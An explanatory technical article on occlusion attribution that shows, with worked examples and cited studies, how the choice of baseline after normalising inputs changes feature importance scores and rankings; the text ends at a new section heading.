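# Occlusion attribution for normalised inputs: how the choice of baseline shapes importance scores

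## What is an occlusion score, and why does it need a baseline?

Occlusion attribution estimates how much each input to a machine-learning model contributed to one of its predictions. An input, or feature, may be a patient's age or a single pixel of an image. To compute a feature's score, or attribution, an analyst replaces its value with a stand-in, runs the model again and records how much the output changed. The stand-in is called the baseline or reference value.

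In symbols, let f be the model, x the input and b the baseline, with one entry for each feature. The occlusion score of feature i is

s_i = f(x) − f(x with x_i replaced by b_i)

A positive score means the model's output is higher with the feature's actual value than with the baseline value, and a negative score means it is lower. The formula uses only the model's outputs, so an analyst can apply it even to a commercial system that is accessible only through an interface.

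Every score is a difference from the baseline, so changing b can change the scores even when the model and its prediction stay the same. Many analysts never consciously choose b. They usually rescale the inputs before training, often by standardisation, or z-scoring, which subtracts the feature's mean and divides by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely values spread around the mean. If the patients in the training data have an average age of 50 with a standard deviation of 10, a 70-year-old enters the model as +2 and a 50-year-old as 0. Zero now stands for the average, though with other kinds of rescaling it stands for a different value. Zero is also a common software default. Captum, a library for models built in PyTorch, uses it when the user gives no baseline, and the documentation page *Occlusion sensitivity* lists the same default for Xplique, a similar library. A user who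 accepts this default on standardised data is comparing every value with the average, perhaps without realising it.

### The calculation, step by step

An invented model estimates a hospital patient's risk of complications from two standardised features, age and the level of a blood enzyme. It first computes a raw score, −1 + 0.6 × age + 0.4 × enzyme, then converts it to a probability with the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. One patient is 70 years old (age = +2) and has an enzyme level one standard deviation above average (enzyme = +1).

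1. Choose the output to explain. This patient's raw score is 0.6, which corresponds to a probability of 0.646.
2. Replace one feature with its baseline. Age goes from +2 to 0, and the enzyme level stays at +1.
3. Run the model again. The raw score is now −0.6 and the probability 0.354.
4. Subtract the new output from the old one. The occlusion score of age is 1.2 on the raw scale, or about 0.29 on the probability scale.
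5. Put age back to +2 and move on to the next feature. The enzyme level scores 0.4 on the raw scale and about 0.10 as a probability.

The first step can change how important a feature appears. Suppose the model had a third feature that raised this patient's raw score from 0.6 to 4. Occluding age would still lower the raw score by 1.2, but the probability would fall only from 0.98 to 0.94. Age would matter as much as before on the raw scale but very little on the probability scale, because a probability close to 1 changes little when the raw score changes.

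Sources differ on which scale to use. Xplique computes the occlusion score from the raw class score, before the softmax converts the raw scores for all classes into probabilities that sum to one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, does the same. *LiteInception* (2026), a fault-diagnosis system for light aircraft, instead uses the drop in the target class's probability, and scores a whole sensor channel by setting it to zero. With several classes, a class's probability can also fall because another class's raw score rose. Both scales are valid, but comparing two sets of scores requires knowing which scale each one uses.

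Because the analyst restores each feature in step 5 before occluding the next, each score measures the effect of occluding one feature with all the others in place. For example, if a model outputs the larger of two features, both equal to 1, and the baseline is 0, occluding either feature alone leaves the output at 1. Both features therefore score zero, although occluding them together would lower the output to 0. Occlusion scores need not add up to the difference between the prediction and the output at the baseline, and a score of zero does not prove that the model ignores a feature.

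An occlusion score also differs from a gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes with a small change in a feature. In the example, the gradient of the raw score with respect to age is 0.6 for every patient. The occlusion score is 1.2 because this patient's age is two standard deviations from the average.

The procedure requires one run of the model for the original input and one more for each feature. This takes little time for two features, or for sixty, but it is an obstacle for images. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) reports that a pixel-by-pixel analysis takes up to several hours per image.

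### From grey squares to single features

The method began with images. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) wanted to know whether an image classifier was locating the object in a photograph or relying on the surroundings. They slid a grey square, much larger than a pixel, across the image and recorded the probability that the network gave to the correct class at each position. The resulting map showed where covering the image lowered that probability.

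In one photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square hid the dog's face. If the ball was still visible, the network's top answer became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest pattern in the network's fifth layer responded to text on the car, but the classification depended most on the wheel. Occlusion measures how much a part of the input affects the final answer, and that effect can be small even when something inside the network reacts strongly to the part.

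In *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) described the simplest form of the idea, which they named Occlusion-1. It sets one feature at a time to zero and subtracts the new output from the old, which is the formula above with b = 0. They also occluded the same image with grey squares of different sizes and got different maps, of which only those made with larger squares focused on the main subject. Captum lets patches overlap and averages the differences from all the patches that covered a feature, so there too a pixel's score depends partly on its neighbours.

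Even in Occlusion-1, what counts as "one feature" is partly a matter of convention. For colour images, Ancona and colleagues set all three colour values of a pixel to zero together. For text, they zeroed all the numbers that represent a word. The choice is easier for a table of patient data, where each column is usually one feature.

### Why something must stand in for a missing feature

Attribution needs a baseline because blaming a cause involves an implicit comparison with the cause's absence, as Sundararajan, Taly and Yan point out in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). Someone who blames a flat tyre for arriving late, for example, is comparing the journey with one on which the tyre held. For a network, the paper represents absence by a baseline input. It holds that most networks have a natural baseline, at which the prediction is neutral, such as a black image for object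 recognition.

A trained network, however, cannot leave an input out, because its first layer multiplies every feature by a weight and so needs a value for each one. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) treats this problem formally, starting from a model as a function of a complete set of features. Removing some of them requires a different function, one that does not depend on the removed features and that agrees with the original model when every feature is present. Replacing the removed features with fixed default values produces such a function, but blurring part of an image does not, because the blurred pixels still depend on the originals.

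Occlusion requires a baseline value to replace the removed input, but any constant meets this requirement, including zero, the mean, or an impossible age of 900. The requirement therefore doesn't determine which baseline to use.

Ancona and colleagues pointed out that a baseline has to come from the same space as real inputs, so the model receives the same number whether it is a genuine value or a placeholder for a missing one. In the hospital example, a patient who is 50 and a patient whose age the analyst has "removed" both enter as 0. The 50-year-old gets an occlusion score of exactly zero for age, however heavily the model relies on age, because the replacement changed nothing. Images have the same problem. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) blacked out patches of brain scans that in some cases already contained black patches.

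The placeholder can also influence the model's prediction. In one scan from the same work, a classifier correctly reported a tumour, but switched to "healthy" after the researchers masked irrelevant parts of the image, even though the tumour was still visible. An occlusion score computed from such an output would partly reflect the mask. Overwriting a single column of a table changes the input much less than masking many patches at once, as the researchers did here, but the mechanism is the same.

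One way to avoid pretending that a feature is absent is to hide features at random during training, so that the model learns to treat the placeholder as "missing". Covert and colleagues distinguish this from ordinary zero-filling, where the model has not learned to do so. Another way is to train a second model without the feature. *Fair Feature Importance Scores via Feature Occlusion and Permutation* (2026) does this and, confusingly, also calls it occlusion. Its score is the change in a measure of bias over a dataset when models that never had the feature are used instead. This calculation needs no baseline. But a retrained model can learn to rely more on other features that carry similar information, so the result describes what can be predicted without the feature, not how the existing model used it.

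A baseline is hard to avoid when the model is already trained. Sarpong and Commey list the usual choices, including the all-zeros vector, the population mean and values sampled from the training data. If the inputs are standardised using that population's means, the all-zeros vector and the population mean are the same point.

### One name for three summaries

An occlusion score applies to a single case. Researchers often want one number per feature for a whole dataset, so they summarise the scores, but they use the same name for different kinds of summary. Four invented cases show how much these summaries can differ. The model predicts class 1 when its output exceeds 0.5.

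| Case | True class | Output | Output with the feature at baseline | Signed score | Correct before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | +0.30 | yes → yes |
| B | 0 | 0.20 | 0.45 | −0.25 | yes → yes |
| C | 1 | 0.55 | 0.40 | +0.15 | yes → no |
| D | 0 | 0.15 | 0.35 | −0.20 | yes → yes |

The signed scores are the most informative for an individual because they keep the direction of the effect, but they average to zero over the four cases. In a linear model with a mean baseline, a feature's signed scores always average to zero over the data used to compute the mean, because values above the mean offset values below it.

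Taking absolute values first avoids the cancellation and gives an average change of 0.225. Kawata, Iwao and colleagues (2023) used this summary in *Prediction of oxygen supplementation by a deep-learning model integrating clinical parameters* to rank the clinical inputs of a model that predicts which COVID-19 patients will need supplementary oxygen. The model used chest CT images and 62 clinical items: 19 on patient background, 9 symptoms and 34 blood measurements. The data covered 738 patients at one Japanese hospital, and the team normalised the clinical items before training. They set each item in turn to its mean for every patient, left the CT image and the other 61 items unchanged, averaged the absolute change in the model's output over all patients and multiplied by 100. Dyspnoea (shortness of breath) ranked first among the background items and symptoms, and lactate dehydrogenase, an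 enzyme that leaks from damaged tissue, ranked first among the blood tests.

The paper describes the model's output as "1 or 0". If the formula used those values, an importance of 5% means that the prediction flipped for one patient in twenty. If it used the underlying probability, 5% means an average shift of five percentage points, which might involve no flips. The formula also takes its mean from the patients being analysed, and the team repeated the analysis on patients from two other hospitals. Average lactate dehydrogenase was about 296 at the first hospital and 368 at the second, so the formula as printed compares the same blood result with a different average at each hospital.

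Kawata and colleagues note that their top two items match earlier clinical reports on severe disease. The match is reassuring about the model but is weak evidence that the scores describe the model correctly. Ancona and colleagues warn that people tend to favour explanations that agree with what they already expected.

The third summary counts mistakes and ignores the size of the change. In the table, accuracy falls from 100% to 75%, entirely because of case C, which had the smallest shift of the four. Cao, Bai and colleagues (2026) used this summary in *FRFNet* for a network that recognises hand movements from electrical recordings of the brain and muscles. Without retraining the network, they set one recording channel to zero throughout each trial and subtracted the resulting test accuracy from the accuracy with all channels. They had already centred the signals, so zero was the channel's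 mean level.

Measuring the fall in accuracy requires the true labels, which the other two summaries don't need. Accuracy changes only when a prediction crosses the decision threshold, so occluding a feature can shift every probability in a dataset and still give that feature an importance of zero. The importance can also be negative, if zeroing a channel corrects more predictions than it makes wrong.

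## What does a baseline of zero mean after the inputs have been normalised?

Cao and colleagues centred the signals first, so they could treat a zeroed recording channel as one held at its mean. If they had rescaled the signals to run from 0 to 1, zero would have stood for the lowest reading. Analysts often choose zero because it looks neutral, and *XAI-Units* (2025), a benchmark that tests attribution methods on models with known correct answers, adopts a zero baseline for that reason. But the model receives only the rescaled numbers, so an analyst has to convert zero back into the original units to find out what value the baseline represents.

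The table does this for common kinds of preprocessing. Its last column uses five invented enzyme levels: 10, 20, 40, 80 and 350.

| Preprocessing | Calculation | Zero in original units | Enzyme example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scaling | x | A literal zero | 0 |
| Z-scoring | (x − mean) / standard deviation | The mean | 100 |
| Min-max scaling to 0–1 | (x − minimum) / (maximum − minimum) | The minimum | 10 |
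| Max-abs scaling | x / largest absolute value | A literal zero | 0 |
| Median-based scaling | (x − median) / interquartile range | The median | 40 |
| Logarithm, then z-scoring | (log x − mean of log x) / standard deviation of log x | The geometric mean | 47 |
| Per-sample scaling | (x − that sample's mean) / that sample's standard deviation | That sample's own mean | Differs between samples |
| Channel-mean subtraction in images | pixel value − mean of its colour channel | The mean colour instead of black | Not applicable |

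The function *sklearn.preprocessing.robust_scale* divides by the interquartile range, which is the width of the middle half of the values. The geometric mean is calculated by averaging the logarithms and converting the result back, which reduces the influence of very large values. In the example, one patient with a level of 350 raises the ordinary mean to 100, above every other patient's level. After plain z-scoring, a baseline of zero represents that mean, so a patient with a level of 80 gets a negative score if the model's output rises with the enzyme level. If the analyst took logarithms first, zero represents the geometric mean, which is below 80, and the same patient gets a positive score.

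When each input is normalised separately, the original value that zero represents depends on the input. TensorFlow's *tf.image.per_image_standardization*, for instance, subtracts the average of all the values in an image, so zero is a dark grey in a dark photograph and a light grey in a bright one.

The word "normalised" doesn't identify which row of the table applies, because it can refer to several kinds of scaling. Pinheiro, de Oliveira and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Feature Scaling In Machine Learning*, use it for z-scoring, min-max scaling and max-abs scaling. *Preprocessing data*, in the user guide for the widely used Python library scikit-learn, uses it only for rescaling each case's input vector to a fixed length, so an input of zero stays at zero.

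Small variations in the normalisation also change what zero means. Min-max scaling to a range of −1 to 1 puts zero at the midpoint between the lowest and highest values, which is 180 in the enzyme example. Pinheiro and colleagues also include a logistic transformation that maps the mean to 0.5 and approaches zero only as the original value falls without limit, so no possible measurement maps to zero. Standardising a yes/no variable puts zero at the share of "yes" cases, a value no individual can have. *Interpreting artificial neural networks to detect genome-wide association signals for complex traits* (2024) codes each genetic position as −1, 0 or 1, where 0 means that the person's two copies differ. The paper used an all-zero baseline with a gradient method, and that baseline represents a genome with two different copies at every position rather than the average genome.

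The meaning of zero also depends on where the rescaling takes place. With scikit-learn, a user can join the scaler and the classifier into one pipeline that accepts raw values. A blood-pressure input of 0 then means a pressure of zero if it is given to the pipeline, but an average pressure if it is given directly to the classifier inside it.

### Rescaling alone does not change the scores

Suppose f takes raw values, and z = (x − μ) / σ is the standardised version of the input, where μ holds the means and σ the standard deviations. Define a second model g that accepts z, undoes the standardisation and applies f, so that g(z) = f(μ + σz). Replacing the standardised feature z_i with a number c gives

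g(z) − g(z with z_i replaced by c) = f(x) − f(x with x_i replaced by μ_i + σ_i c)

Both sides are the same occlusion score. Setting c = 0 replaces the feature with its mean in original units, and setting c = −μ_i / σ_i replaces it with a literal zero in those units. The same argument holds for min-max scaling, with the minimum in place of μ and the range in place of σ. It also holds for logarithms and any other rescaling that can be undone, because occlusion uses the model's output at only two points and both points stay the same.

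Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) list a version of this property, affine scale invariance, among the desirable properties of an attribution method in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. A Shapley value is a feature's contribution averaged over all the orders in which features can switch from absent to present. Affine scale invariance requires a temperature to get the same attribution in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) explains that the input, the baseline and the model must be converted together. An analyst who converts the input and the model but leaves the baseline at 0 has changed the baseline temperature, because 0 °C is the freezing point of water and 0 °F is about −18 °C.

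Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) showed the consequences in an early experiment with handwritten digits in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*. They trained a network on images in which black was 0 and white was 1. They built a second network for the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so that black was −1 and white was 0. Each first-layer neuron that had computed w·x + k now received x + m, where m is the shift of −1 in every pixel, so they changed its constant from k to k − w·m to cancel the shift. The two networks had identical weights and outputs, and both classified 98.3% of digits correctly.

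Integrated gradients, an attribution method that adds up gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input, nevertheless produced different maps for the two networks when the baseline was zero. Zero was black for one network and white for the other. When the team used the lowest pixel value in each dataset, which was black in both, the maps were identical. The team did not test occlusion, but the equation above implies that a zero baseline would likewise turn a pixel black for the first network and white for the second.

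The team then tried shifts that varied across the image, adding a checkerboard or a faint drawing of a cat to every digit and again cancelling it in the first layer. Integrated gradients gave different maps even with the black baseline, and the cat showed up in the explanation of a digit. The black baseline uses the lowest value in the dataset, which is a single number, so it can't account for a shift that differs from pixel to pixel. A baseline that uses a separate mean for each pixel can, because adding a constant to one pixel in every image changes that pixel's mean by the same amount.

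Kindermans and colleagues took these results as evidence that the methods are unreliable. That conclusion seems too harsh for integrated gradients, which gives the same attributions whenever the baseline moves with the data. The experiment is better evidence against reusing a baseline of 0 in a new encoding without checking what input it represents. The team noted that normalising the data to counter the shift would have kept many of the methods consistent, but warned that this would not work for every possible transformation.

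### How a default of zero can reverse a ranking

An invented risk model adds 0.02 × systolic blood pressure to 1 × creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly. Blood pressure has a mean of 130, a standard deviation of 20 and a minimum of 90. Creatinine has a mean of 1.0, a standard deviation of 0.5 and a minimum of 0.4. To summarise a feature's occlusion scores over all patients, the analyst squares them, averages the squares and takes the square root. For a linear model this root-mean-square score is

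|weight| × √(standard deviation² + (mean − baseline)²)

| What zero stands for | Default of zero after | Blood pressure | Creatinine | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mean | Z-scoring | 0.40 | 0.50 | Creatinine |
| A literal zero | No scaling or max-abs scaling | 2.63 | 1.12 | Blood pressure |
| The minimum | Min-max scaling | 0.89 | 0.78 | Blood pressure |

The model makes the same prediction for every patient in all three rows. With a mean baseline, the second term under the square root disappears and each score is the feature's weight times its standard deviation. With any other baseline, the score also depends on how far the average patient is from the baseline. A literal zero raises the score for blood pressure most because mean blood pressure is 6.5 standard deviations above zero, compared with 2 for creatinine. Its score of 2.63 is therefore high mostly because no living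 patient has a blood pressure near zero, rather than because blood pressure differs between patients.

If an analyst switched from z-scoring to min-max scaling and left the baseline at its default, the ranking would reverse. Using the rescaled mean as the baseline would restore the old ranking without changing the scaling.

### Retraining can change the model as well

The equation assumes a fixed function, but analysts usually choose the scaling before training, and many training procedures give different results on differently scaled data. One reason is regularisation, a penalty on large weights whose effect depends on the features' units. The scikit-learn guide warns that common penalties assume centred features with similar variances.

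Suppose the two features are uncorrelated and an analyst refits the risk model, adding a penalty of 0.25 times the sum of the squared weights to the average squared error. In raw units, the penalty halves the weight of creatinine to 0.5 but hardly changes the tiny weight of blood pressure. With the mean as the baseline, the root-mean-square scores are 0.40 for blood pressure and 0.25 for creatinine. If the analyst standardises the features before fitting, the penalty shrinks both weights by a fifth, and the scores are 0.32 for blood pressure and 0.40 for creatinine. The ranking reverses even though the baseline is the same patient in both cases.

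How much this matters depends on the type of model. Pinheiro and colleagues trained 14 kinds of model on 16 datasets, with 12 scaling methods and with no scaling. Performance depended strongly on the scaling for logistic regression, support vector machines and two kinds of neural network, but hardly at all for random forests and gradient-boosted trees. Decision trees split cases by whether a value is above or below a threshold, so rescaling moves the thresholds without changing which cases fall on each side. However, they compared performance, not attributions, and two equally accurate models can rely on different features.

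*SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) found that subtle preprocessing choices can significantly change the explanations produced by SHAP, a family of methods that approximate Shapley values. For occlusion, an analyst can distinguish the effect of a changed baseline from that of a changed model by converting the baseline back into original units and keeping that value fixed. Any remaining difference in the scores comes from the model.

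### Does correcting the baseline repair the scores?

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, ran simulations in which they knew the true effect of every feature. They added up the effects of 12 equally strong features, plus random noise, and trained neural networks to predict the resulting outcomes. The features in each dataset were either all numerical, with linear, piecewise linear or discontinuous effects, or all categorical, with 4 or 12 categories. They ran each setting 200 times.

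For numerical features they compared no scaling, z-scoring and max-abs scaling. For categorical features they compared four encodings:

- label encoding, which numbers the categories
- one-hot encoding, which gives each category its own 0/1 column
- dummy encoding, which does the same with one column fewer
- binary encoding, which writes each category's number in binary digits

They then measured the correlation between each feature's attributions and its true effects over 1,000 test cases. They tested methods based on gradients, on passing the output backwards through the network's layers, and on approximate Shapley values, but did not test occlusion.

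With z-scoring and common encodings, most methods agreed with the true effects and with one another. Plain gradients were the main exception. Without scaling, with max-abs scaling, or with label-encoded categories, methods with a zero baseline became less accurate and less stable as the effects became more complex. The networks predicted numerical data about equally well under every scaling, so poorer models are unlikely to explain this. Koenen and Wright suggest that zero was no longer a neutral point in the data. When they used each feature's mean as the baseline instead, the correlations recovered and nearly matched those of the Shapley-based methods.

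This supports converting the baseline along with the data, but the evidence only partly applies to occlusion. In a model that adds up the effects of its features, changing the baseline shifts all of a feature's occlusion scores by the same amount, which doesn't affect correlations. In the blood pressure example, the scores correlate perfectly with the true effects under all three baselines, even though the ranking reverses. A poorly chosen zero would lower the correlation for occlusion only if the network had learned something other than a sum, which is most likely for inputs far from its training data.

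In another simulation, Koenen and Wright let only 10 of 20 features affect the outcome and checked whether those 10 received the largest absolute attributions in each case. Methods that used the feature means as a single reference did noticeably worse than Shapley-based methods, which use many references, although the two groups had produced similar correlations. Plain gradients, which had failed the correlation test, separated relevant from irrelevant features almost perfectly when the effects were linear. Using the mean therefore corrected how a feature's scores varied from case to case, but it did not make the ranking within a case a reliable guide to which features affect the outcome.

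### Whose mean is it?

A mean baseline is the average of a particular group of cases. scikit-learn's standard procedure calculates the means from the training set and reuses them for new data, so zero still represents the training average even if the model is used at a hospital with much sicker patients. Recalculating the means at each hospital changes what each patient is compared with, as with lactate dehydrogenase in the Japanese study of supplementary oxygen.

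The choice of group matters within a hospital too. Suppose blood pressure averages 130 overall and 140 among patients in their seventies. In the invented risk model, a 75-year-old's pressure of 135 gets an importance score of +0.10 against the overall mean and −0.10 against the age-group mean. The age-group mean is half a standard deviation above the overall mean, so the analyst can make the second comparison by changing the standardised baseline from 0 to 0.5, without retraining or rescaling anything.

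For measurements over time, the mean can be taken over the whole recording or separately at each time point. Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification*, averaged the training recordings at each time point. This baseline keeps the typical shape of a movement, whereas a baseline of zero is a flat line if the signal was standardised with one overall mean. In their SHAP tests, the average usually performed about as well as an all-zero baseline, and sometimes better.

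Analysts often fill in missing measurements with the mean as well. After z-scoring, a patient without a creatinine test then has a creatinine input of 0, the same as a patient with an average result, and gets an occlusion score of 0 for that feature. If half the patients in the invented example had no creatinine test, creatinine's root-mean-square score would fall from 0.50 to 0.35. Blood pressure, at 0.40, would then rank first because the hospital ordered fewer creatinine tests.

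Filling missing values with the mean creates a different mismatch if the analyst uses min-max scaling and a zero baseline. A patient who never had a creatinine test then has a filled-in value 0.6 above the baseline, so creatinine gets a score of 0.6.

Mean-filling can also change what the model learns. Doctors tend to order tests for patients they are worried about, so a flexible model may learn that a value of exactly 0 signals an untested and probably healthier patient. Occluding a high creatinine result would then partly show what the model predicts when nobody orders the test. Adding a column that records whether the test took place lets the model distinguish an untested patient from a tested patient with an average result. The baseline can then represent either case, provided the analyst chooses one and sets both columns to match.

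*From Abstract to Actionable* (2025), which compares ways of removing features for Shapley values, argues that filling in values obscures the exact benchmark behind each score. For a fixed baseline, publishing its values in the original units and naming the group they came from would solve much of this problem.

### What the software fills in

Captum's default baseline is 0, however the inputs were preprocessed. Users can instead pass one number for all features or a separate value for each, so they can use a mean baseline with unscaled data too.

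After the usual preprocessing for photographs, a baseline of zero corresponds to grey. PyTorch's recipe *Model Interpretability using Captum* notes this, and the reason is that it subtracts channel means of 0.485 for red, 0.456 for green and 0.406 for blue, on a scale from 0 to 1. To cover part of the image with black, a user of this recipe would have to pass about −2.12, −2.04 and −1.80 for the three channels.

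Captum's own tutorial, *Model Interpretation for Pretrained Deep Learning Models*, is inconsistent on this point. It uses the same channel means and correctly describes its occlusion baseline of 0 as a grey patch. Earlier, however, it describes integrated gradients as starting from "the black image", although the code supplies no baseline and so starts from the same grey.

MATLAB instead fills the covered area by default with the "channel-wise mean of the input data", according to MathWorks' *occlusionSensitivity*. The page uses "input data" for the image under examination, which suggests that the fill is that image's own average colour, not the training set's. Its example passes raw pixel values to the function, so setting the mask to 0 there would give black. The same photograph and network could therefore produce different maps in Captum and MATLAB purely because their defaults differ.

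### A study that set every feature to zero

*Deep learning for deterioration prediction of COVID-19 patients* (Mehrdad, Shamout and colleagues, 2023) used occlusion on models that predict whether a patient will die, enter intensive care or need intubation within the next 3 to 24 hours. The data covered 37,006 patients in New York, and the models received 24 hours of heart rate, oxygen saturation and temperature, along with basic patient information. The team set one feature at a time to zero across the whole test set and measured how much the models' performance fell.

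They do not explain what zero stood for, but their description of the preprocessing gives most of the answer.

| Feature | Coding | Meaning of zero |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate, oxygen saturation, temperature | Z-scored | A constant average reading for 24 hours |
| Sex, vaccination, hypertension, obesity | 0 or 1 | Whichever group has the code 0 |
| Diabetes | Three 0/1 columns, one per category | No category at all, if all three columns are zero |
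| Age | Groups numbered 1 to 18 | A group below the youngest |
| Time since second vaccine dose | Months | A dose within the past month |

Age had the largest effect among the basic patient information and is also the feature for which zero is least realistic. If each age group spans five years, the average patient, aged about 64, is in group 13, and zero is more than three standard deviations below that. As with setting blood pressure to a literal zero, some of the fall in accuracy could come from giving every patient an impossible age.

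The team's other performance measures offer some protection against this. One of them, AUROC, is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient who deteriorated above one who did not. In a model that adds up separate contributions, giving everyone the same age contributes the same amount to every raw score, so the choice of age does not affect the ranking or AUROC. These networks are not purely additive, so the protection is only partial. Repeating the test with the average age group as the baseline would show how much of the result depends on using zero.

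For the vital signs, zero is a plausible value, but it is closer to the typical values of the healthier patients. Heart rate averaged 94.0 among the 6,104 patients who deteriorated and 82.9 among the 30,902 who did not. If the team standardised with the mean of all patients, zero is about 85 beats per minute. With equal numbers in each group, it would be about 88. Setting the whole series to zero also removes every rise and fall over the 24 hours, so the result combines the effects of the patient's level and its changes.

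Heart rate was the most important vital sign in these models. When the team trained one of them on patients without COVID-19, oxygen saturation ranked first, and the team suggested that heart rate may be a distinctive marker of deterioration in COVID-19. However, the two rankings come from different models and may also use different baselines, since the paper does not state whether the team calculated new means for the second group.

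## How does the baseline set the score of a numerical variable?

In the COVID-19 study, setting a feature to zero gave every patient an average heart rate but an impossible age. The effect of such a choice on a single score is easiest to work out for a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

f(x) = w_0 + w_1 x_1 + … + w_n x_n

Replacing x_i with b_i changes one term of this sum. The other terms cancel when the analyst subtracts the new output from the old one, which leaves

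s_i = w_i (x_i − b_i)

The score is the feature's weight times its distance from the baseline. With standardised inputs and a mean baseline, the baseline value b_i is 0, so the score is the weight times the number of standard deviations between the patient's value and the average.

### One patient and three baselines

In the invented risk model, systolic blood pressure has a weight of 0.02 per mmHg. One patient has a pressure of 150.

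| Baseline | Score | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, 130 | 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 | How much does this pressure add, compared with the average patient's? |
| Clinical target, 120 | 0.02 × 30 = 0.6 | How much does it add, compared with a pressure that is on target? |
| Minimum, 90 | 0.02 × 60 = 1.2 | How much does it add, compared with the lowest pressure in the data? |

All three scores are correct. The mean is useful for asking what is unusual for this hospital, and the target for asking what treatment has yet to achieve. The minimum is harder to justify because it depends on a single extreme patient, and few doctors would want a comparison with that patient.

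Moving the baseline from 130 to 120 adds 0.2 to every patient's score. A patient with a pressure of 170 therefore scores 0.4 more than this one under any baseline, so the choice of baseline doesn't affect comparisons between patients on one feature of a linear model. It can change comparisons between features, as with the reversed ranking of blood pressure and creatinine.

The sign of the score can change too, as it did for the 75-year-old patient. Many analysts discard the sign and keep only the size. Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, regret this, because in medicine the sign could help to identify new markers of disease. They want a positive attribution to mean that increasing the feature pushes the prediction towards the class being explained. Under the linear formula, a positive score has that meaning only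 for patients above the baseline. A patient with a pressure of 110 scores −0.4 against the mean, even though higher pressure raises the risk score for everyone. To interpret the sign, a doctor also needs to know whether the patient is above or below the baseline.

### Zero at the baseline, large scores far from it

Under the linear formula, any value equal to the baseline scores zero, which is why the 50-year-old in the hospital example scored zero for age. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives a more extreme hypothetical case, a patient whose blood sugar is 0. With an all-zeros baseline, integrated gradients gives blood sugar no importance, although such a level would be fatal. Occlusion gives the same result. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) describes a similar problem in medical images, where integrated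 gradients with a black baseline gives a dark lesion zero importance.

Using the mean as the baseline gives scores near zero to values close to the mean, which are often the most common. If blood pressure follows a bell curve with a mean of 130 and a standard deviation of 20, about 38% of patients have a pressure between 120 and 140 and so score between −0.2 and 0.2. Their low scores fairly reflect that their blood pressure is not unusual, but are misleading about whether the model uses blood pressure, since it applies the same weight to every patient.

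Deng, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods*, extended the argument to models that are not linear. A Taylor expansion approximates a smooth function from its slope, its curvature and its higher derivatives at one point. If d = x_i − b_i is the distance from the baseline, the occlusion score becomes

s_i = f′ × d − ½ f″ × d² + …

Here f′ and f″ are the slope and curvature of the output with respect to feature i, measured at the patient's actual value. Every term contains d. Deng and colleagues conclude that using the same baseline value for every feature may lead a method to overestimate the importance of features whose values are far from the baseline and underestimate the importance of those close to it. In an image with a black baseline, for example, white pixels are up to 255 units from the baseline and black pixels are 0 units from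 it, so the white pixels stand out even if the object of interest is black.

In *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021) argue that a baseline is biased if it is much farther from the input in some features than in others. They recommend baselines that are about equally far from the input in every feature, and discuss two ways to choose them. The first adds the same constant to every feature, but they note that this usually makes little difference to the model's output. The second adds small random amounts and averages the results over many draws.

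The complaint is reasonable for images, since a black pixel can matter as much as a white one, but it is less convincing for blood pressure. The invented model gives a patient with a pressure of 190 a higher risk score than a patient with 150, and an importance score that ignored distance from the baseline would not reflect this. In a linear model, shifting every standardised feature by the same constant would produce scores proportional to the weights and identical for all patients. These scores would measure sensitivity, and would be closer to a gradient than to an explanation of one patient's prediction. The group's position also changed. Its first two papers included unbiased baseline selection among three principles for a good attribution, but *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) does not include it among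 its three.

Distance is also only half of the score. For any smooth model,

s_i = (x_i − b_i) × (average slope between b_i and x_i)

with the other features fixed at the patient's values. Morasso and colleagues split integrated gradients in a similar way, into a distance and an accumulated gradient, and note that the distance gives more weight to the samples farthest from the baseline. But if the output levels off or turns back between the baseline and the patient's value, the average slope is small and a distant value can score very little.

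### When the output curves

Some measurements, such as body temperature, are dangerous when they are too high or too low. Suppose a model's output is f = z², where z is one standardised feature. The occlusion score is then z² − b², where b is the baseline value of that feature.

| Patient's value z | Score against the mean, b = 0 | Score against b = 1 or b = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 4 | 3 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 |
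| 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 |

When the baseline is the mean, no patient has a negative score, because a patient at the mean has the lowest possible output. The scores therefore can't average to zero over the population, whereas in a linear model they would. When the baseline is b = 1, every patient less than one standard deviation from the mean gets a negative score.

A value can be far from the baseline and still have a low score. With b = −1, a patient at z = 1 is two standard deviations from the baseline but scores zero. The output falls from 1 at the baseline to 0 at the mean, then climbs back to 1, so the average slope is zero. The score correctly reflects that the two values lead to the same output, but it doesn't show that both are worse than average.

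Changing the baseline still shifts every patient's score by the same amount, since the last column is always 1 below the middle one. If the feature interacts with others, the shift is no longer the same for every patient, because it depends on their other values.

### The average input and the average output

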